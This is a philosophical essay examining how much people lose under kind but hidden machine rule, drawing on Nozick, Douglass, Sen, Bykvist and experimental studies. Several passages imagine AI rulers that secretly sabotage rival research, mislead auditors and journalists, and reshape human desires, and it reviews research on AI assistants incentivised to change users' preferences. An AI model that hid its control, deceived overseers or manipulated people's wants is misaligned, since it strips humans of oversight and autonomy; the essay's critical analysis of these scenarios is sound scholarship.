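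In 1989 Nozick returned to the experience machine, now supplied by friendly beings from another galaxy. He considers a version in which everyone shares the same illusion, and finds it less objectionable, but still objectionable. He wants our choices to be real and free, not just to seem so. He also insists that contact with reality is good for us whether or not we want it, which makes his argument an objective one and separates him from defenders of the preference account. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, the preference account implies that the minority who want to plug in would be better off doing so.

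### Does a harm have to be felt?

Bramble defends the opposite view, known as the experience requirement, which holds that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. He finds it intuitive that anything else fails to "touch" a person in the right way. For those who don't share the intuition, he argues that if something could harm people without affecting their experience, it could also harm them after they died. But he thinks nothing can benefit or harm the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson both became hugely famous after their deaths, and in his view this does not make their lives any less unfortunate.

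Bramble admits that the argument isn't decisive, since posthumous fame might have done van Gogh a little good without making up for years of misery. A more direct reply is that the businessman, unlike a dead man, still has a marriage, a career and plans, and they are not what he thinks they are. Harm might therefore require that a person be alive, but not that they feel it. That would rule out harm to the dead but not to living people who are deceived.

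Hedonists also try to explain away opposing intuitions. Bramble doubts that the businessman's life could feel the same as that of a man whose family loved him, because no family could fake love for years. Their timing would be off, they would miss his moods, and he would lose some of the pleasures of love without knowing why. Cochrane takes Truman in *The Truman Show* to be happy, but Bramble likewise thinks he is miserable because the people around him don't care about him, and that this is why he is drawn to the one woman on the set who does. The experience machine may fail for the same reason. Bramble notes that many people would happily plug in together with their friends. He accepts that plugging in would be best if a machine could somehow supply all the pleasures of love.

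The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this breaks the rules of the thought experiment, because Nozick stipulates a machine that simulates being loved perfectly. Even if Bramble's explanation works for love, it doesn't carry over to government. Affection shows in many small gestures, but a tax office run by a machine might feel just like one run by people. Hidden rule is therefore a cleaner test of the experience requirement than the businessman's case, but intuitions about it are much weaker. Many people are sure that the businessman is badly off, but far fewer would be sure that a happy person is badly off because they are mistaken about who runs the treasury.

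According to *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), Roger Crisp thinks evolution can explain why people value accomplishment and authenticity, which casts some doubt on whether either has any value apart from enjoyment. One possible explanation is that people who didn't mind being fooled would have lost a lot of food to people who fooled them. But evolution also explains why we like pleasure and hate pain, and Crisp doesn't conclude that those have no value. His argument therefore needs some reason to trust one product of evolution and not the other.

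Rawlette (2010) argues that people may get the most pleasure in the actual world by valuing things such as honesty or friendship for their own sake. If so, even a hedonist should expect people to recoil from the tank, so this reaction is poor evidence against hedonism.

### What people choose in experiments

Nozick never checked whether people would refuse the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested this with first-year marketing and philosophy students, and most refused. But their refusal may only reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

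To test for this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a 2010 paper. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and to say whether they would leave. He told some nothing about their real lives, others that they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and others that they were millionaire artists in Monaco.

Weijers asked about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was his status quo. Nearly all of his best experiences had happened in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked people recruited online a similar question but stipulated that Boris would be equally happy either way.

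| Question | Sample | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Would you plug in? (Weijers) | 79 | 84% |
| Would you leave, if your real life is in prison? (De Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Would you leave, knowing nothing of your real life? (De Brigard) | Part of the 72 | 54% |
| Would you leave, if you are really a millionaire? (De Brigard) | Part of the 72 | 50% |
| Which is best for Boris, if the machine is more fun? (Weijers) | 77 | 45% |
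| Which is best for Boris, if he is equally happy in both? (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only one figure from De Brigard's study, the 13% who chose to leave, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was. That figure comes from the version where leaving meant waking up in prison, and wanting to avoid prison is not a bias. When students were told nothing about their real lives, slightly more than half chose to leave. Nearly all of them would have stayed if they had cared only about keeping what they had, or left if they had cared only about reality.

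De Brigard also tried a version which stressed that life outside would be nothing like the one participants knew, and 59% chose to stay. When Basil Smith (2011) ran a comparable test on a more varied group from two countries, 71% chose to stay. Even these figures may overstate the bias, because people who leave the machine also lose everyone they know, and it is reasonable to want to keep your friends.

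An earlier round of Weijers's experiments better shows the size of the bias. When students advised a stranger on whether to connect, 48% of 93 were in favour. When the stranger had already split his life equally between the machine and reality, 60% of 124 were in favour. Removing the status quo therefore raised support by about 12 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant difference. Asking about a stranger may matter more, since only 16% of Weijers's students would plug in themselves, though the figures being compared come from two rounds with different wording. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* likewise mentions participants who would refuse the machine for themselves but advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

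The wording changed between the two rounds in a way that bears directly on control. In the earlier round, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while in the later one they only *felt* as if they did. If real choice mattered a great deal, support for the machine should have fallen sharply, but it fell only from 60% to 55%, which could easily be chance. Most of the students probably paid little attention to the phrase. Still, this is the closest any of these studies comes to testing attitudes to control that people don't notice, and the students showed no sign of minding it very much.

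Another worry is that people don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that ignored those terms, such as that the machine might break down. Philosophers did no better in Guido Löhr's 2018 study, where such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the other people who did. But even if we leave out the 34%, the refusers in Weijers's study outnumber those who would plug in by more than three to one.

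Rowland's result seems to show that reality matters to almost everyone, but it may matter to them very little. Only one of the 73 people who chose the real life for Boris explained that it made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that reality was a "freebie" in this experiment, because Boris would be equally happy in both lives. If you think there is even a 1% chance that reality is good for him, you should choose it. Choosing reality is stronger evidence when the person gives something up for it. Someone whose life is at 6 out of 10, and who turns down a machine life at 9, must think that contact with reality is worth more than 3 points, not just more than zero.

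Comparing life under kind, hidden rulers with an equally pleasant free life has the same flaw. Nearly everyone would pick the free life, and their choice would show almost nothing about how much worse hidden rule is. To find out, researchers would have to ask how much health or comfort people would give up to avoid rulers they would never know about, and nobody asked this in any of these experiments.

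Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) came a little closer to testing hidden rule by asking about pills as well as an experience machine. Only 29% of their participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their overall functioning. A pill leaves people among their real friends in the real world, as hidden rulers would. If that explains the difference, and not just that people find pills less alarming than machines, then much of the aversion to Nozick's machine comes from losing contact with the real world and would not carry over to hidden rule.

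Newer work has not settled the dispute. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives pure pleasure and no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought it a good future to aim for, but respondents may have been judging whether it was morally right or worthwhile rather than whether it would be good for those inside. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes much of the reluctance to use such machines to status quo bias and dislike of risk. Together, the experiments suggest that status quo bias explains only part of the refusals, and that most people think contact with reality is good for a person but will give it up for enough happiness.

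### What is wrong with the Matrix

Pryor's essay is more useful than Nozick's for thinking about machine rule, because he looks for something that people inside the Matrix would value and seem to have but would really lack. Eating real steak doesn't qualify, since most people care only about the taste. He considers scientific knowledge, because physicists in the Matrix are wrong about the basic laws of nature, but thinks this would upset few people besides physicists. Relationships matter much more. He asks people to imagine moving to a distant colony with their memories wiped, and to choose between real friends and perfect imitations with no inner life. Most people he knows would take the real friends, even if their apartment had more cockroaches. But people in the Matrix have real friends, because other humans are plugged into the same simulation.

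Pryor concludes that the worst thing about the Matrix is political. The people in it are slaves, perhaps contented ones, because machines decide how far they can shape their own future. Since the simulation always represents the end of the twentieth century, he supposes that the machines must reset it every few decades. Someone who wants to open a restaurant may well succeed, but a reset will undo the work of anyone seeking lasting social change. Computer scientists who try to build an artificial intelligence will probably keep failing, because the machines will sabotage them. Pryor thinks the Matrix might not be so bad if it involved real people and no enslavement.

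This argument applies well to hidden rulers in the real world, since being in charge of your own life means the same thing inside a simulation as outside it. But it rests mostly on what the machines do. They reset history and wreck people's work, which frustrates wants and prevents achievements. Rulers who could interfere but never did would cause none of this damage. This would be like the case of the islanders' machine with its broken cable, where the loss of welfare was small at most.

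Hidden rulers, however, could hardly avoid interfering. A machine that rules openly can let people write whatever they like about it, but one that rules in secret has to stop the journalist who gets too close and mislead the auditor who notices the missing electricity. It also has to spoil any research that could produce a rival machine or expose its own existence, and let politicians believe that they govern. Keeping the secret would therefore seriously harm a fairly small number of people, who would spend their careers on work that could never succeed. A prime minister, for example, would be wrong about her whole working life, though someone like a fisherman might lose almost nothing.

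This also shows that people can feel a harm without discovering its cause. The computer scientist whose experiments keep failing is keenly disappointed, but she blames herself or bad luck. Even someone who accepts the experience requirement has to count her years of disappointment as a harm of hidden control.

### How much ignorance helps

On a hedonist view, not knowing about the control spares people fear and humiliation, but it doesn't help people whose work the machines secretly spoil. Ignorance probably still does more good than harm, because everyone would escape the fear and only a few people would discover the control.

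On the preference account, people who want a say in how they are governed usually have that desire frustrated even if they don't know it. Their ignorance can make things worse by leading them to waste their efforts. Suppose a woman spends thirty years trying to reform a parliament that decides nothing. If she had known that machines were in charge, she might have chosen a goal she could achieve, such as restoring a river or raising money for a school. She has no say in politics either way, but because the machines' rule is hidden, her life's project fails too.

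Ignorance is a loss on any objective account of welfare that counts knowledge as a good, particularly when people are wrong about something as important as who governs them. It also reduces their autonomy, since Raz's conditions for autonomy include independence from manipulation. People who don't know their rulers exist can't object to them or decide how to live under them.

Being able to object matters even if only experience counts, because kind machines can make mistakes. Suppose the machines, out of misplaced caution, block young people from risky careers, and the resulting boredom lowers the average person's welfare by 0.3 points a year. If people knew the machines were responsible, they would complain, and the machines might drop the policy after five years, when each person had lost 1.5 points. If people didn't know, they would blame a bad job market and lose 18 points each over sixty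 years. Suppose also that knowing about the machines causes unease that lowers welfare by 0.2 points a year, or 12 points over the same sixty years. Each person would then lose 13.5 points under known rule and 18 under hidden rule, so people would be better off knowing.

The result reverses if the machines can find the mistake themselves. They might notice that young people were bored, or read the complaints sent to a government that was only a front, and end the policy after five years anyway. The loss would then be 1.5 points under hidden rule and 13.5 under known rule. But some mistakes would be very hard to detect this way. If people disliked the machines' control itself, no one would know to complain about it.

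## Whether contentment cancels the loss when circumstances or rulers produced it

Machines that ruled openly could still avoid complaints by making people content with their rule. People have argued for centuries, often with slavery in mind, about whether such contentment makes up for a lack of freedom.

### The contented slave

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who began life as a slave in the Roman Empire, taught that our judgements and desires are up to us, while our bodies, property and reputations are not. Someone who wants only what is up to him always gets what he wants, so no master can take away his freedom. By this standard, wise people under machine rule would lose nothing important.

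In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Isaiah Berlin objected to the idea that people become free by giving up whatever wants they can't fulfil. He compared this to dealing with a wounded leg by cutting it off. If the idea were right, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allowed. But Berlin's objection is about freedom, and he granted that self-denial can bring serenity. Someone who thinks serenity is most of what makes a life go well can agree that a contented slave is unfree and still think he is doing fine.

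Epictetus's students also worked on their own desires, for reasons they could explain, whereas slaveholders tried to change the desires of the people they enslaved. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, recalls in his *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) that whenever his conditions improved, he wanted freedom more and began planning how to get it. He concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". By this he meant that the master had to damage a man's reason until he could see nothing wrong with slavery.

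Holidays served the same purpose. Slaves had the days between Christmas and New Year off, and masters liked them to spend the time drinking, so that they would be as glad when the holiday ended as when it began. In *New Relations and Duties*, a chapter of his second autobiography, Douglass adds that masters disapproved of slaves who worked for money during the break, because a man who made three dollars in the holidays might realise he could make three hundred in a year.

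Douglass also gives a reason to distrust reports of contentment. Slaves almost always said they were content when strangers asked about their masters. One man who told the truth turned out to be talking to his owner, who sold him to a trader from Georgia. Surveys under machine rule would be just as unreliable if people feared the machines were reading the answers.

The masters could stop a man wanting freedom only by wrecking much of the rest of his mind, which harmed him on any objective account of welfare and probably deprived him of a lot of pleasure too. Machines with a better understanding of the brain might remove that one desire and leave a person's intelligence intact. This may not be possible, since someone who can still reason about freedom may argue herself back into wanting it. If it is possible, Douglass's strongest complaint wouldn't apply.

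### Sour grapes

Wants can also change without anyone trying to change them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox as its model of adapted wants, which are wants that have changed to fit what a person's situation allows. The fox stops wanting the grapes through a process he is unaware of, unlike a Buddhist who chooses to give up a craving. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster sees this process as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

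Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, raises two problems for judging societies by how well they satisfy people's wants. First, his loss of desire doesn't seem to justify keeping the grapes from him. Second, if wants could adapt to anything, this standard would give no guidance, because every arrangement would satisfy people equally. Machines deciding whether to let humans keep their parliaments then couldn't decide by asking what people would want, since people would end up happy either way.

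In practice, people's wants change less readily than that. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants, 160 people rated six preferences related to an event they were planning, and rated them again two weeks after it. Several of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale after only 17.5% of the events. Two weeks is a short time, but these people didn't adjust to everything at once.

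The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in Mathison's *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), remarks that beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they have to keep going. Sen thinks it would be a serious mistake to infer that they have lost little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes meeting malnourished women in a dry region of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong, and then they began to protest. Nussbaum would judge a society by what its people are able to do and be, and her list of these abilities includes taking part in politics.

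These examples don't transfer easily to kind machine rule. The women in Nussbaum's example of the dry village were hungry, and hunger hurts whether or not people complain, so even a hedonist who looked closely would find much of the harm. Under kind machine rule, everyone would have food and clean water and would lack only political power. Sen and Nussbaum show that contentment doesn't make up for malnutrition, but their argument extends to the lack of a vote only if we already agree with Nussbaum that taking part in politics belongs on her list of central capabilities.

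### In defence of adapted wants

Adapting is often sensible. A girl who hopes to be a ballet dancer might grow far too tall, take up rowing and love it. Nobody would say her pleasure in rowing counts for less because she started after a disappointment. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many adapted wants are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person herself approves of them on reflection. If someone no longer wants a vote, and is glad on reflection that she doesn't, Bruckner's approach gives us no reason to override her.

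Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), criticises outsiders who are too quick to diagnose adapted wants. A woman who eats last and least may know that she needs more food, but may be keeping the goodwill of in-laws she depends on, which is a reasonable bargain in a bad situation. Treating her as unable to judge her own interests is disrespectful and mistaken. Khader is suspicious only of wants that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably drop in better ones.

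Khader's approach suggests an experiment in which machines let some of their contented subjects live for ten years in a town that governs itself, then ask whether they want to return to machine rule. If most did, it would be hard to insist that their earlier contentment was fake. The machines could still close the town whenever they liked, but the experiment would at least show what people wanted after trying both.

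Bruckner's test is easier to cheat, because machines could alter the standards people use to appraise their wants. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a small-scale version of this problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if those people judge that it makes them better off. But some choices change a person's values, and then she may approve of the nudge only because it changed her. If machines altered everyone's minds to approve of their rule and then held a referendum on it, they would win. The vote would accurately show what people now wanted, but not whether the alteration had been good for them.

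### Happiness that is a person's own

L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), tries to answer Sen without letting outsiders decide what is good for people. On his account, someone is well off if she is happy with her life and her happiness is informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning the facts she lacks would not change her judgment of her life, and autonomous if she can examine her values and choose them for herself.

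On Sumner's account, people decide for themselves how much information matters. Suppose a man living under secret machine rule rates his life at 8 but would rate it at 4 if he learned the truth. His welfare is then already 4. If the truth wouldn't change his rating, his welfare is 8. Mathison points out that, oddly, learning the truth in the first case would make the man miserable without making him any worse off. He suggests that Sumner could avoid this by counting only part of the drop in advance, such as half. The man would then be at 6 until he found out and at 4 afterwards.

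Nobody can waive the autonomy condition, though, because a person whose values came from someone else isn't giving her own verdict. Sumner also refuses to replace her verdict with an outsider's, so he concludes that her welfare is undefined. Mathison objects that Sumner himself requires a theory of welfare to cover every case. The gap also affects the case this report needs to assess. If machines have reshaped what people want, R is undefined, and so is the loss L.

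Fred Feldman would discount non-autonomous happiness, but then somebody has to decide which happiness to discount. Mathison imagines Prince Harry growing up on wine so fine that an ordinary good dinner makes him think his life is going terribly. Harry didn't choose his tastes, but he is surely better off than he thinks. A machine ruler could say the same about us, and call the desire for self-government an expensive taste acquired by growing up in democracies. The best reply is that people in democracies can hear the case against democracy and change their minds. But a machine could also let its subjects hear the case for freedom, after making sure that the case wouldn't persuade them.

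Discounting works even worse for unhappiness. If happiness of +10 counts as only +5 when indoctrination produces it, symmetry suggests that misery of −10 counts as only −5. In Mathison's example, George is cheerful until a cult teaches him that life is nasty and the world is about to end. This makes him wretched, and it would be absurd to say he is only half as badly off as he feels because his beliefs came from the cult. A rule that indoctrination always lowers welfare would put George at −15, but it would also make Prince Harry worse off than he thinks. Mathison concludes that the best option is to drop the autonomy condition for unhappiness.

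Requiring happiness, but not suffering, to be autonomous before it counts in full matters if attempts to make people content sometimes go wrong. Suppose machines alter everyone's mind, and half the population ends up at +8 and the other half at −8. The average is 0, but it falls to −2 if we halve the happiness because it isn't autonomous. A ruler who tampers with minds then gets partial credit for successes and full blame for failures. That seems about right to me as a way to judge rulers, but less obviously right as a measure of how well the happy half are doing, since they feel just as good as anyone else at +8.

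### Four ways to become content

People under machine rule could become content through ordinary adjustment, as a former minister might get used to gardening. They could also be content because they grew up without ever knowing a human government. The machines could persuade them to be content, or alter their minds directly with a drug or an implant. For a hedonist, pleasant feelings from all four sources count equally. The other accounts of welfare distinguish between them to some extent.

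| Origin of contentment | Preference account, counting informed wants | Sumner's account | Objective account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adjustment | Counts | Counts if people can still question their values | Adds pleasure, but doesn't restore lost goods |
| Upbringing | Counts | Counts if people learned to question their values | The same, with a further loss if it stunted their abilities |
| Persuasion | Counts if it didn't rely on falsehoods | Counts if it was honest and left people able to disagree | Manipulation is a further loss of autonomy |
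| Direct alteration | Counts, since information wouldn't undo it | Undefined | A further loss of autonomy, unless people asked for it |

The preference account gives surprisingly little reason to object to altering people's wants directly. Correct information removes a want that rests on a false belief, but an implanted want may not rest on any belief. People might also ask for an alteration themselves. A smoker who has a machine remove her craving is using a more effective method to do what Epictetus recommended.

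The four origins also overlap. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that making a choice can change what people want, most often when their wants were already weak or uncertain. Many people's desire for human government may be weak or uncertain, if they have hardly ever thought about it. Kanwal and Tran also argue that any system that structures how people act will shape what they come to want. If so, a machine ruler would change people's wants even if it tried not to.

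Talking to chatbots already changes people's preferences, even when the conversations aren't meant to persuade. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and then assigned them a partner at random. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had originally wanted. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when they became personal.

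In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state combines several of these methods. It stunts some embryos with alcohol, gives babies electric shocks when they reach for books, plays slogans to sleeping children and hands out a pleasant drug called soma. Almost everyone likes their work and their rank. Most readers are horrified, but the novel is a poor test of whether reshaped wants are bad in themselves, because its citizens have also lost much of their intelligence and nearly all love, art and science. A world whose people kept these and only lacked the wish to choose their rulers would be much less horrifying. John, the outsider in the novel, claims the right to be unhappy. He is demanding freedom, and someone could agree that he should have it while thinking he would be better off with soma.

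### Wants that rulers create and then satisfy

Rulers could also add new wants. Suppose machines gave everyone a strong daily desire to salute the nearest camera, then installed enough cameras for everyone to fulfil it. Ines, the bus driver who lost 8 points a year when she lost her say in government, would gain 10 from two such desires of strength 5. By a simple sum of fulfilled wants, machine rule would have made her better off. This is Parfit's imagined addiction with a political purpose, and the result is just as hard to believe.

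Mathison quotes a 1980 letter in which Peter Singer wrote that "the creation of desires which we then satisfy gains us nothing". On this view, a new desire counts as a negative, and satisfying it only brings the total back to 0. Ines's saluting would then be worth 0. But Singer later gave up the view, because even the luckiest people die with some desires unsatisfied, so every life would have a negative total. One could apply the view only to desires that rulers create, but a defender of the preference account would then need to explain why a desire's origin matters when its strength and fulfilment are the same.

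A more promising question may be whether people like what they have come to want. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a chatbot's inner workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with its user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults were due to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided relationships, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

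Wanting something more while liking it less is a much milder version of what happens in addiction. A hedonist would see little or no gain in satisfying such a want, and so would Heathwood, who counts only wants for things that genuinely attract us. But if people loved the saluting, both would have to see a gain in it. The best remaining complaint would then be that the machines wasted their subjects' time, which could have gone into friendship or music.

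### Whose verdict counts?

When machines change something a person already wants, the same life may be good by the new want and bad by the old one, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example, Marta loves politics and her independence, while Joel is poor and anxious and doesn't much care who governs him. The machines treat both of them well and alter both their minds.

| Who is judging | Free life | Life under the machines |
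|---|---|---|
| Marta before the alteration | +8 | −6 |
| Marta after it | −2 | +7 |
| Joel before the alteration | −3 | −1 |
| Joel after it | −5 | +6 |

The effect of machine rule on their welfare depends on which of these scores we use.

| Rule | Marta | Joel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self judges both lives | −14 | +2 | −12 |
| The later self judges both lives | +9 | +11 | +20 |
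| Both selves judge both lives, with equal weight | −2.5 | +6.5 | +4 |
| Each self judges only the life it leads | −1 | +9 | +8 |

Judging by the earlier self means that Marta's objections still count even if they are erased. But this standard would also hold people to values they no longer have. A man who hated the countryside at twenty and loves it at sixty isn't badly off for living there. The standard also doesn't work for people who grow up under the machines, because they have no earlier self who wanted anything else. If machine rule lasted for centuries, nearly everyone would be in this position.

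If we judge a change by the standards of the person it produces, almost any successful alteration counts as a benefit. Jennifer Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, The Self, and Radical Change* (2019) that theories that consider only a person's future welfare, measured by what she will be like then, cannot easily explain why many radical changes seem bad for us. Marta today would presumably give up a great deal to avoid becoming someone who was glad to have no say, but by this rule, her fear is a mistake.

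Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, treats a person as a collection of selves with different values, and he would give each some weight. He developed the idea while deciding whether to adopt a child, which he knew might change what he cared about. On this view, Marta loses from machine rule if her earlier self gets more than about 39% of the weight, and gains if it gets less. If we weight the selves by how long they last, and she spends twenty years free and sixty altered, her earlier self gets 25% and she gains 3.25 points. Under that weighting, machines could raise her score by altering her sooner or keeping her alive longer.

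The last rule in the table comes from Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). He thinks that how good a life is for you depends on how much you would like it while living it, and that how you would feel about it if you led a different life is irrelevant. On his view, we should compare how much free Marta likes her free life with how much altered Marta likes her life under the machines.

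One of Bykvist's own examples shows how strange the results of this rule can be. Suppose a woman rates her free life at 0, which is neutral, and would rate life under the machines at −2. The machines take over and make her more cheerful, so that she now rates her life under them at 6 and a free life at 8. She prefers freedom both before and after, but on Bykvist's rule she is better off under the machines, because 6 is more than 0. This is easier to accept once we notice that her gain comes entirely from the added cheerfulness, which would have put her at 8 if she could have had it without the machines' rule.

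Bykvist's rule is the most convincing of the four for a change nobody engineered. It is less convincing for machine rule, and he doesn't claim it settles such cases. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life and are already rational and autonomous. He also says his theory doesn't deal with conflicts over time or with the creation and satisfaction of new wants, and Marta's case involves both.

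### Systems that change the wants they serve

Engineers face a practical version of this problem because they usually train AI systems to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when the system can change what people want. In their first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self would be horrified.

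In simplified form, the system maximises

**U = Σₜ R(aₜ, θ)**

where aₜ is what the system does at step *t*, θ is the person's state of mind, and R is the score that someone in that state of mind gives to the action. The formula leaves open whether θ should be the person's state of mind at the start, at the end or at each step as it happens.

Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 before the conversion and +100 after it. If each step is scored by Bob's state of mind at the time, three steps of exposure total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change of mind. If a person's average score after the change would be higher than the best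 she could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead always has an incentive to change her, and a permanent ruler could plan very far ahead.

Using Bob's starting state of mind protects him if he starts out ordinary, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him at it.

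They compare eight rules, including one that uses the wants people would have developed without the system. Each rule either encourages influence that people may not want or is extremely cautious. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if the person, in every state of mind they could be in, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look good. If Bob hated exercise until a system got him into running, most people would approve.

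We can't judge from satisfaction scores alone whether a change of wants was good for someone, and we can learn little from them about whether a ruler is kind. A machine that maximised satisfaction would produce a contented population whether it had improved people's lives or only lowered their demands, and its figures could look the same in both cases.

Later work tries to limit the influence instead of looking for one correct rule. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, from 2026, warns that systems tied to people's past preferences will drift out of step with a changing society, so a ban on all influence isn't the answer. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system may change what people want only within certain bounds. For example, it shouldn't set their passing desires against their deeper values, and they should be able to endorse the whole process at the end. A thorough enough alteration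 would meet both conditions, because it would align all of a person's wants and leave her grateful. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs. Those limits would rule out much of what a machine ruler might do to make people content, but no human could enforce them under permanent machine rule.

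## Compared with what: today, a free future, or no people at all

Joel, the poor and anxious man whose mind the machines altered, gained from machine rule whichever self judged, partly because his free life was so bad. If a free society would otherwise have used the same technology to end his poverty, the same treatment by the machines might have left him worse off. The choice of baseline, B in the loss formula, can therefore change whether the result is a gain or a loss, as well as its size. Suppose an average life scores 6 out of 10 today, 7 under kind machine rule and 9 in a free future with equally good technology. Machine rule is then a gain of 1 compared with today, a loss of 2 compared with the free future and a gain of 7 compared with human extinction, as long as 0 means a life no better than none.

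### Present lives

People usually judge a change by what they had before, so life today is the obvious baseline. Rule by kind machines could do well by this standard. Better medicine and an end to poverty would help billions of people, most of whom feel they have little say in public affairs to lose.

But everyone alive today will grow old and die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the effects on people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He is asking when to build the machines, but the same reasoning applies when we compare life under their rule with life today. A healthy 70-year-old can expect perhaps fifteen more years. If the machines that take power also cure ageing, she could live centuries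 longer, with the loss of her right to vote as the only harm to her.

Her gain comes from the cure, though, and obedient machines could have found it too. Comparing a subjugated future with today shows whether people would be worse off than we are, but it mixes the effects of subjugation with those of everything else that changes. To find out how much subjugation itself harms people, we have to compare two futures with the same medicine and equally capable machines, where people can overrule the machines in only one.

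### What people might have had

How much people would lose compared with a free future depends on how good that future would have been, and writers on existential risk tend to think it could be extraordinarily good. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three ways for humanity to lose its potential: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Rule by kind machines might count as the third, even though it doesn't sound terrible, depending on what "potential" means.

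Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers several meanings. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, hardly anything could destroy it. She imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best future is still possible, yet they will almost certainly never get it. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course. But many of the disasters that worry people would happen precisely because humanity didn't, so this measure assumes them away. Greaves concludes that potential should mean expected value, which we get by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

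**V₀ − V₁ > α × (V₀ − V₂)**

Here V₀ is the expected value of the future before the event, V₁ is the expected value if the event happens, and V₂ is the expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The fraction α sets how much of humanity's future an event has to destroy. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V₀ is 1,000, because free people would probably settle other planets and live well there for millions of years. Extinction would leave 0. A takeover by kind machines that keep ten billion people on Earth in great comfort would leave 40. That takeover destroys 960 of the 1,000, so it is an existential catastrophe even if everyone on Earth lives better than anyone does today. Similarly, the EA Forum's wiki entry on dystopia says that classical utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible,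 might count it as a dystopia if everyone lived permanently as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because a world designed for happiness could contain much more of it.

Whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe tells us fairly little about how well people live after it. Most of the missing 960 would have gone to people on other planets who now never exist, and their absence doesn't make anyone on Earth worse off. The people who live under the machines lose only a small part of the 960, such as the gap between the 7 that someone on Earth gets and the 9 she could have had. On the other hand, Greaves judges value impartially, so she thinks it need not be a catastrophe if intelligent and sentient machines replaced humans as the dominant species. A galaxy of happy machines could make up the missing 960 while the people on Earth were miserable.

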